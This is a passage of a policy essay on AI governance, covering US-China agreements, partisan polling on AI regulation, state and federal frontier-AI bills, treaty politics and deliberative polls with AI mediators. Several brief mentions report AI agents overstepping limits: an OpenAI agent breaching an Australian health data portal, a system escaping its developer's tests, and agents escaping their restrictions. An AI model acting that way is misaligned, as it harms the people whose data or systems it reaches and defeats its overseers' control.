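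Leaders who can make a deal in a week can drop it just as quickly. The Shenzhen understanding depends on what two presidents remember agreeing to, and neither the channel nor the Accord has a penalty for abandoning it. Scrutiny of the understanding is also weak, because parliaments and journalists have no treaty text to compare the governments' conduct with.

Small deals also leave out people they affect. According to VOA, Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal there. Australia would have received no warning through a channel between Washington and Beijing. Leaving it out is dangerous as well as unfair, because the country where an agent does harm may be the first to notice. Singapore signed Pax Silica's declaration on secure supply chains one day before the American government put Singaporean companies under its new licensing rule. The people who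 use the six companies' models have no say in choosing the auditors.

### Do small deals replace broad ones?

Deals among a few countries have sometimes led to larger ones. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union wrote the 1963 test ban before other countries joined it, and the two superpowers presented a joint draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the UN. Both times, other countries had a text they could read, criticise and sign. The Shenzhen understanding is unwritten, so other countries cannot yet sign it.

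The American government seems to want its small deals to be substitutes for broader governance. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has warned against letting dialogue drift towards global governance, and Trump would rather let companies police themselves than impose new rules. A company could likewise present the Accord to legislators as proof that legislation is unnecessary.

The developers' proposals, by contrast, would include more actors. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next, at least four times as long as Anthropic's own waiting period. He also wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. OpenAI has called on other leading developers to match its commitment never to build superintelligence in a way that surrenders human control. Both companies compete with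 firms that have promised less, so they have a selfish reason to support broader agreements.

The incident channel will also need help from outside the two governments. It cannot carry much information until companies have to report incidents to their own governments, and negotiators would save time by adopting a definition of an incident that scientists and other countries already use. The Accord could also help, but only if the companies publish the minimum standards due on 31 January 2027. Legislators could then write the standards into law, and the Paris signatories could use them in their common framework.

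## Does party polarisation prevent lasting coalitions on AI?

A federal law would bind American developers more firmly than the promises they made in Paris or at the White House, but it would need votes from both parties. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of each house. Republican and Democratic voters want fairly similar things from AI regulation, but their representatives have found it much harder to agree on a bill.

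### What voters of both parties want

Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, report that 58 per cent of Americans wanted strict government regulation of AI in April 2025. By early 2026, 65 per cent thought the government had done "too little", according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*. Cawley (2026), in *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*, gives results by party from a poll on particular precautions by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules. Two more recent polls, both from the autumn, are a national one in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) and one of Georgia voters in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026).

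| Date and sample | View | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, US adults | Government should strictly regulate AI | 54% | 66% |
| February–March 2026, 1,330 US citizens | Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 53% | 77% |
| Published June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | The industry needs regulatory guardrails | 77% | 82% |
| Same poll | AI should have a guaranteed off switch | 83% | 88% |
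| Same poll | Safety tests before release should be mandatory | 72% | 72% |
| September 2026, US adults | AI is developing "too fast" | About 50% | About 75% |
| October 2026, 1,000 likely voters in Georgia | Government should do more, rather than companies regulating themselves | 61% | 82% |

The parties agree most about precautions that seem to have no downside, such as an off switch. They differ more on questions that are partly about the present government. A Democrat who thinks the government has done too little may be reacting to President Trump as much as to AI. The AI Policy Institute also has an interest in showing that its proposals are popular, and none of the questions Cawley reports mentions a downside.

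Eichen and colleagues found that party made no significant difference once they controlled for respondents' ideology, age, race, education and other characteristics. But ideology accounts for much of the difference between Republicans and Democrats, so controlling for it makes the parties look more alike than they are.

### Whom voters trust

Republicans and Democrats are about equally worried about AI, but they differ more in whether they trust the United States to regulate it. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, compare two Pew Research Center surveys. In June 2025, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, in a survey of 5,023 adults. In March of that year, 54 per cent of Republicans but only 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United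 States to regulate AI effectively, in a survey of 3,605 adults. Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union to do so than their own country.

Trump had returned to office two months before the March survey, so these answers probably reflect who was in power and could reverse under a Democratic president. If so, an AI regulator would always face distrust from roughly half the country, and which half would depend on the president's party.

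Republicans and Democrats have also moved apart in their opinions of OpenAI. According to The Washington Times (2026), the Axios Harris poll, an annual ranking of company reputations published in May, scored OpenAI 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point in 2024. For Anthropic, ranked for the first time, the gap was 1 point. A few months earlier, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because the company refused to let them be used for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Even this public attack by the president had evidently not divided the parties over Anthropic.

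Neither party has a settled advantage with voters on AI yet. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51 per cent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. In September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll on which party voters trust more to handle AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage. Many respondents had probably not made up their minds, since the two polls put different parties ahead.

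### Risk and ideology in seven countries

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each respondent saw pairs of invented regulatory proposals and had to choose one from each pair. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. The researchers estimated how much each feature mattered by comparing how often people chose proposals with and without it.

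Respondents chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. They also preferred government to company control, and international to national rules, but each of these preferences was only about a quarter as large. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally, favoured safety more strongly. Being on the political left or right made no difference.

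This is good evidence that views on AI do not simply follow from a person's general politics, but it is weaker evidence about American parties. The result on ideology combines seven countries and measures where voters sit on a left–right scale, not their loyalty to a party. The invented proposals also named no politician, whereas every real bill does.

Respondents in five of the seven countries favoured international rules, but those in the two that matter most did not. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. An American president who signed an AI agreement could therefore expect little public resistance to the idea of one, but also little enthusiasm.

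### How an issue becomes partisan

Most people have no settled view on a new policy question. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that they form one largely from what political leaders tell them. If leaders of both parties agree, well-informed voters on both sides move towards the same view. If leaders disagree, the voters who follow politics most closely adopt their own side's position first, and the views of the two parties' voters diverge.

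Climate change became partisan in roughly this way. In the late 1990s, similar shares of Republicans and Democrats told Gallup pollsters that global warming had already begun to have effects. Ten years later, the gap was more than 30 points. The scientific evidence had become stronger in the meantime, but the parties' leaders had taken opposite sides on what to do about it. COVID-19 became partisan within months. Trump and Democratic governors gave very different accounts of the danger in 2020, and mask-wearing soon followed party lines. Vaccination later did too, even though Trump's administration had paid for much of the work on the vaccines.

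The Trump administration has given similar signals about AI. In July 2025 the president signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which told agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality and named diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to both. The order is about political slant in chatbots, which has little to do with whether people can control them. But a voter who hears mainly that AI rules are about "woke" software has a reason to distrust all AI rules.

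Two months later Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that existential risk was an "ideological fixation". According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, he mentioned it alongside social equity and climate "catastrophism". That placed the fear of losing control of AI among causes that Republicans associate with their opponents.

There are signs of the pattern Zaller described. In 2023 Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats, by 59 to 46 per cent. By June 2026 Democrats were more worried, by 56 to 49, according to the Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Most of the change came from the most ideological members of each party, who tend to follow politics closely. Concern rose from 45 to 63 per cent among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, but changed little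 among moderates in both parties.

AI is still much less polarised by party than climate change became. About half of Republicans were worried about AI in 2026, and the September poll found that most people in both parties wanted the government to keep it under human control. Republican leaders have also not taken a consistent position. Trump signed the White House Accord in September 2026, and in October Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backed a "kill switch" for models that escape control (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). But polarisation could grow quickly if one politician made AI central to a party's identity. An analyst quoted in GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* compares that possibility to what Trump did with trade.

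### State laws

States have passed the only American laws specifically for frontier AI. California's has been in force since January 2026 and requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will also require large developers to pay for annual independent audits from 2028, which no other state does, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

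All three states have Democratic governors and legislatures, but frontier regulation also has some Republican support in Utah, one of the most Republican states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator there, proposed a bill with duties much like California's: a public safety plan, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers. It passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill did not pass. Four months later, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

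Colorado, a Democratic state, has also retreated. It passed a broad AI law in 2024, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the federal Justice Department both sued over it. In May 2026 its Democratic governor signed a weaker replacement before any court had ruled. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC complained that the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements. In these two cases, pressure from Washington and industry explains the retreat better than the party in charge of the state does.

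### The vote of 99 to 1 and what followed

Congress's most striking display of unity on AI came on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's tax and spending bill. The ban would have withheld federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure from states that disobeyed. Seventeen Republican governors also opposed it, as Eichen and colleagues point out.

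Senators needed to agree on very little to remove the ban. Someone who wanted strict AI rules and someone who merely disliked federal interference in state affairs could both vote for removal, and neither had to say what should replace the ban. The near-unanimous votes in 2012 for the multi-stakeholder model of internet governance also required little agreement, and four years later the parties split over the handover of ICANN.

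The vote did not settle the matter either. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so supporters of a single national standard still needed Congress to override state laws, which is called pre-emption. Pre-emption has caused more trouble for AI bills than any question about safety.

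Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill pre-empting state laws, according to LawAI. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her to act. Their draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, combined federal safety duties with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) lists industry, civil society and labour groups among the draft's opponents. The House Democrats' own commission on AI also criticised it, according to McGuireWoods, and 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

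On 23 July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. It would require independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers, and bar states from adding their own requirements in those areas. The members of this cross-party coalition gave quite different reasons for supporting the bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, liked that it spared small companies. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an AI system that had escaped its developer's tests that week. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire".

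It had not reached a vote when the election changed the bargaining. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### The midterms

Democrats won both houses in November 2026. They will have at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report. This lowers the number of Republicans they need but does not remove the need:

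- To pass an ordinary bill through the Senate, 60 − 56 = 4 Republicans.
- To override a veto, 67 − 56 = 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 290 − 259 = 31 in the House.

These figures assume that every Democrat votes for the bill, which is far from certain.

Sources disagree about how much AI influenced the election result. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few races outside local contests and ballot measures. Both can be true, because a voter can care about an issue without it changing which candidate she prefers. Data centres also raise worries about electricity bills and water, so they mattered to many people who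 have no opinion on frontier models.

Two campaign groups spent heavily on the midterms to influence AI policy. Public First, which wants stricter regulation and received money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules and is backed by the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 10 of Public First's 17 candidates won (59 per cent), compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48 (85 per cent). These win rates are weak evidence of public opinion because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats.

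The candidates the group supported also did not always side with its funders. It spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, and Donalds then backed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Public First helped elect Democrats but also supported Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has since worked on one of the strictest bills in Congress.

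These groups spend in both parties because each wants a majority that no single party can provide. Individual donors have been less balanced. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, and the OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, both mostly to Republicans. Democrats campaigned against the industry and won. If these donors keep favouring Republicans and Democrats keep campaigning against the industry, voters may come to see regulation as a Democratic attack on Republican donors, which is the kind of signal that made climate policy partisan.

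### Three federal proposals

After the election, Trahan rewrote the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than itself, an arrangement called floor pre-emption. Obernolte is still talking to her but has not signed on to the new version. Two other proposals appeared soon afterwards, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who tests the models | What the government could do |
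|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, original, July 2026 | 3 Republicans, 3 Democrats | Independent auditors | Halt a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Refuse to license a model for release |
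| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside companies | Block a release, set safety standards and require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the proposals and the only one with a Republican backer, Maloy, which suggests that bipartisan bills need not be weak. But it would need the support of four Republicans in the Senate, and Maloy sits in the House. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, a long delay given how much models changed in the previous 18 months.

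None of the three newer proposals overrides stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. It also removes the single national standard, which Obernolte wanted most from the original bargain. Democrats had accepted that standard in exchange for Republican and industry support of federal audits, but the election made some of them less willing to do so. Hashim expects a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act to pass in early 2027, partly because Republicans may now feel freer to defy Trump. But regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", as Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out, so the group's supporters can block a bill with 41.

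### Do the polls survive contact with the bills?

Voters can support an off switch for AI without agreeing on who should control it. Congress has to decide that, as well as who pays for the tests, what happens to a company that fails them, and whether California may set stricter requirements. Pollsters rarely ask voters these questions, and when they have come close, voters have agreed less. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach, but there was little agreement on who should regulate AI.

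The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that, as of early December, there was no consensus on which ideas should go into a final bill or whether it should override state laws. Party loyalty explains only part of this, because on pre-emption a Utah Republican, Fiefia, sides with a Washington privacy group against the technology companies' trade association. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia criticised a three-year override at a debate on 1 December, arguing that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

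Narrow bills hold their coalitions together better. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill to protect children who use chatbots (Office of Sen. John Curtis, *Curtis, Schiff Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children from AI Chatbot Risks*). Schiff also joined Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, on a bill to let AI companies share information about foreign attempts to copy their models (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to make developers liable when AI agents hack someone. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate incidents as well as write bills.

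Politicians risk little by sponsoring a bill, so this activity is weaker evidence than a vote would be. Still, it suggests where agreement in the polls is most likely to become law. Incident reporting and outside audits appeared in the original FRONTIER Act and are still among the leading proposals after the election. Lawmakers can adopt both without deciding how fast AI should advance, the question on which voters and parties are furthest apart.

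### "Beating China" as an argument against rules

The Trump administration's AI policy centres on winning a race, particularly against China, and on removing regulations that might slow American companies, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The race argument sways voters when a poll presents caution as a way of losing. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll of September 2026 in which 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritise keeping the lead. Nine months earlier, Fox News had found much more support for caution, but its question asked people to choose between managing risks and developing AI rapidly to stay ahead of "countries like China", without asking them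 to accept falling behind.

On AI, foreign rivalry and party division reinforce each other. If a Democrat proposes slowing development, Republicans can call the proposal a gift to Beijing, and a Republican who supports it risks the same accusation from a primary opponent.

The argument is much stronger against some rules than others. A mandatory pause, or a licence that takes months to obtain, could reduce the United States' lead. Reporting an incident within 72 hours could hardly do so, and protecting a whistleblower takes no development time. Houchin argued the opposite when she introduced the FRONTIER Act, saying that guardrails and innovation are both necessary to stay ahead of adversaries. A company also does little to defend the United States against China if its agents escape or its model files leak.

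The administration has not applied the argument consistently to chips, either. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 American chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records released by the Republican chair of a House committee, although none of those had shipped. Members of both parties now want Congress to restrict such sales. Fear of China has thus held together a cross-party coalition for export controls while weakening the case for domestic rules.

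### Negotiating with two sides at once

A president who wants an AI agreement with China has to satisfy Beijing and enough people in Washington. The political scientist Robert Putnam called this a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). Governments bargain with each other at the first level, and each has to win approval at home at the second. Putnam called the set of agreements that could win that approval a country's "win-set". A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

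An invented example shows how polarisation shrinks the range of agreements the United States could ratify. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so if all 100 vote, it passes only if the 67th most willing senator supports it. Suppose possible agreements are rated from 0 to 10 by how much inspection of American laboratories they allow, and Beijing will accept nothing below 4.

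| | The 51st senator accepts up to | The 67th senator accepts up to | Possible treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties overlap | 6 | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Parties far apart | 6 | 2 | None |

A majority of senators would accept inspection at level 4 in both cases. The treaty still fails in the polarised Senate, because the 67th vote has to come from the other party. In the Senate elected in November, the treaty would need the votes of at least 11 Republicans.

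Putnam also saw an advantage in a small win-set. An American negotiator can tell Chinese officials, truthfully, that the Senate would never approve what they ask for, and may get better terms as a result. This works only if there is still a deal that both sides could accept.

Presidents can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement on their own authority, as Trump has done with the incident channel and the understanding in Shenzhen, but the next president can cancel such an agreement just as easily. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama without a Senate vote, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump. In AI diplomacy, the US position has reversed without a change of party. The first Trump administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found an international partnership on AI in 2020, as CSIS points out, but the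 second rejects global governance of AI altogether.

Foreign governments take this into account. Suppose Chinese officials are 90 per cent sure that the current American president will keep a promise of restraint, but think there is an even chance that the next will drop it. Their confidence that restraint will last through both presidencies is 0.9 × 0.5 = 45 per cent, which is below the 50 per cent at which restraint becomes the better choice in the assurance game. An agreement that made sense between the two current leaders would then fail because of American elections, even if both were sincere.

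Ratification helps a treaty last but doesn't guarantee it. The Senate approved the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles by 93 votes to 5, but the United States later withdrew. A polarised Senate can still approve treaties. In 2022 it approved an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, on gases that warm the climate, by 69 votes to 27. American manufacturers supported the amendment because they already made the substitutes and wanted access to foreign markets. A treaty on AI might attract Republican votes in the same way if American developers already faced its duties at home and wanted Chinese competitors to face them too.

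That makes domestic law important to foreign policy. If Congress required developers to report serious incidents to the federal government, a president could share those reports with Beijing under an executive agreement, without asking the Senate to approve a treaty. A successor could stop sharing them, but companies would still have to report until Congress repealed the law, which would also take 60 votes in the Senate.

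## Do citizens who deliberate agree across party lines?

Ordinary opinion polls find that Republicans and Democrats want similar precautions on AI, but respondents rarely have to weigh those precautions against their drawbacks. In organised deliberation, a random sample of citizens does weigh them, hearing the arguments on each side and discussing them with people they would not normally meet before giving an opinion. In the best-documented American experiment of this kind, supporters of the two parties moved closer on most of the questions that divided them, but most of that change had disappeared within a year.

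### How a deliberative poll and a citizens' assembly work

A deliberative poll has five steps, which Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) set out in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*:

1. Researchers survey a random sample of the public before anyone has seen the material.
2. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee whose members hold different views checks it for balance.
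3. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups, which the organisers put together at random. A trained moderator leads each group.
4. Each group agrees on questions to put to panels of experts who disagree with one another.
5. Participants answer the first survey again, in confidence. Where possible, a control group answers both surveys without attending.

Nobody votes, and the groups do not have to agree on anything. A citizens' assembly also starts with a random draw, but its members usually meet over several weekends and write joint recommendations. The recommendations give politicians a text to act on, but writing them jointly makes it harder to tell whether members changed their minds or merely gave way to the others.

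### Five hundred voters in Dallas

In September 2019, 523 registered voters from around the United States spent a long weekend deliberating in a Dallas hotel, in an experiment called "America in One Room". They met in groups of about 13 to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 stayed at home.

Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The parties were extremely polarised on 26 of these, with majorities on opposite sides and at least 15 per cent of each party at opposite ends of the scale. The table gives the average ratings for five of the 26.

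| Proposal | Republicans before | Republicans after | Democrats before | Democrats after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.1 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Keep protecting immigrants who arrived illegally as children | 4.6 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 9.3 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 3.3 | 2.6 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Give every newborn a savings bond | 2.7 | 1.4 | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.5 | 3.0 | 8.1 | 7.9 |

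Fishkin and colleagues found that the parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, and that the change was statistically significant on 20 when compared with the control group. The Green New Deal was one of the exceptions. But the average Republican and the average Democrat, who started on opposite sides of the midpoint on all 26 proposals, finished on the same side on only nine.

Usually only one party moved towards the middle. Republicans did so on immigration, while Democrats lost enthusiasm for expensive economic programmes, partly because of the national debt.

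Affective polarisation also fell. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' average feeling towards Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' towards Democrats from 20 to 35. The control group barely changed. People who began with the most extreme opinions warmed to the other party the most. Both sides still rated their own party at least 30 points higher than the other.

Deliberation may do less to bring the parties together on AI than on extremely polarised issues. Of the 21 proposals in Dallas that were not extremely polarised, the parties moved significantly closer on only five. AI probably belongs with these proposals for now, since the parties are not nearly as far apart on it as on immigration. A deliberative poll on AI would be more useful for finding out which costs and risks voters of both parties accept than for bringing the parties closer.

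### Why discussion can also divide people

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein expected most political discussion to have the opposite result. In *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002), he argued that a group tends to end up with a more extreme version of the view it started with, because its members mostly hear arguments for the side it already leans towards and adjust their opinions to fit in.

In a 2005 experiment in Colorado, Sunstein and two colleagues put liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs into separate groups to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative.

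A deliberative poll is designed to block both causes. Mixed groups, balanced briefings and opposing experts ensure that participants hear each side's case. Moderators must not reveal their own views. Because there is no show of hands and the final survey is confidential, participants can change their minds, or refuse to, without the group knowing. Fishkin and colleagues also think people reason more carefully when they expect to explain their views to others.

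The Dallas results fit this account, but they do not show which of these features matters, because the control group did not attend an event. In earlier deliberative polls, information alone changed few opinions, so the discussion probably matters. Citizens' assemblies that debate a shared text and vote openly on it lose some of the protection against social pressure.

### What was left a year later

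For *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed both groups again. They combined the 26 polarised questions into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but rose to 4.01 ten months later, reversing about 70 per cent of the change. Across all five subjects, the long-term effect disappeared once the researchers allowed for changes in the control group. Warmer feelings towards the other party faded similarly.

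Fishkin and colleagues reply that this does not matter for public consultation, whose purpose is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is fair if a government acts on the result quickly, but a coalition that must keep its support through the next election needs opinions that last.

Shortly before the 2020 election, 60 per cent of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31 per cent for Donald Trump, compared with 45 and 41 per cent in the control group. The researchers attribute this difference to a lasting interest in politics, because participants followed the campaign more closely and knew more about who controlled Congress. But participants were slightly more liberal than the control group from the start, which may explain part of the difference.

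A Republican leader could easily attack these results, even though the organisers took care over balance. Participants moved to the left on four of the five subjects and to the right only on the economy, and a year later they favoured the Democratic candidate by 28 points. Fishkin and colleagues note that another election could favour the other party.

### Deliberations about AI

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberative poll on Colorado's AI law. The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67 respectively. The law covered algorithms that make predictions about people. Participants discussed the use of these algorithms in workplaces, health care and housing, and the legal duties of the companies that build and use them.

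The deliberation had no apparent effect on the law. Colorado's legislators had already postponed the law after technology companies rejected a compromise, Kiowa County Press reported. Seven months after the deliberation, the state adopted the weaker replacement.

A second poll, in November 2025, asked 503 people in the United States and India how AI agents should behave. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part in the project, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to these riskier tasks if an agent had to protect privacy or get the user's approval before acting. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms rather than guess.

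Companies could adopt these preferences without any new law, but nothing requires them to. The lab's summary does not compare Republicans with Democrats, so it is not evidence that the parties agree.

French-speaking Switzerland held a citizens' assembly on AI in the same month. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers invited 7,000 randomly selected people, of whom 734 answered a survey and 177 volunteered for all four days. They then chose the assembly's 40 members from the volunteers by weighted draw.

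People on the right were less willing to take part. Those who placed themselves at 8 or above on a left–right scale of 0 to 10 made up 11 per cent of survey respondents but 7 per cent of volunteers. The draw raised their share to 8 per cent, or three people. An American assembly would have to correct any similar imbalance, because a party whose supporters stayed away could easily dismiss the result.

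The 40 Swiss participants agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, labels for work made by humans and help for people who have to change careers. They also wanted limits on autonomous decision-making by AI systems. They addressed the proposals to politicians and society at large, and no authority had promised to act on them.

In November 2026 a panel of about 150 randomly selected citizens from all 27 EU member states gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy. AI was one of several subjects. The Commission said the recommendations would "inform" its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy in call to close political gaps*.

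None of these four exercises asked Republicans and Democrats to agree on limits for frontier AI. That question would suit an assembly better than a technical investigation would. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that ordinary citizens can develop norms about safety and responsibility but are badly placed to work out the technical causes of an incident, partly because the details could be dangerous to share. An assembly could discuss how much risk the public should accept from companies like OpenAI, but it would be badly placed to work out why OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions.

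### Machines as mediators

Deliberation is hard to extend to millions of people, partly because it needs so many skilled moderators. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI could do some of that work. The system was called the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate. The research took place in Britain and had 5,734 participants.

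The system uses two language models. Participants first write their opinions on a question, such as a disputed public policy. One model drafts several statements the group might agree on, and the other predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft. Participants criticise the chosen statement, and the system revises it.

About 56 per cent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those by human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). They rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups that used the AI were less divided afterwards, unlike groups whose members only read each other's opinions. The AI wrote its statements in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes.

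According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the system's first statements gave majority and minority opinions roughly proportionate weight, but its revised statements, written after the criticisms, gave minorities more than their share. That might reassure a party that expected to be outvoted, but the final text may misrepresent what most of the group wanted.

A more basic worry is that the system looks for whatever statement people will endorse, and a statement on AI could win wide approval by requiring nothing of anyone, as the New Delhi declaration did. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports a related objection by the scholar Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus.

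Later researchers have tried to reduce the work participants must do. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but people must still read, write and return as the discussion develops. It proposes delegating the discussion to AI representatives. This would remove the limit on how many people can take part, but probably also much of the benefit. If people in Dallas warmed to their opponents because they had spent a weekend with them, delegating the discussion would not have the same effect.

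Early trials suggest that personal contact matters to participants too. In the London borough of Camden, the think tank Demos held online sessions on social care with 41 randomly selected residents, partly by audio only. Several said they would rather have seen each other, according to Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*.

### Unexpected allies and unwelcome chatbots

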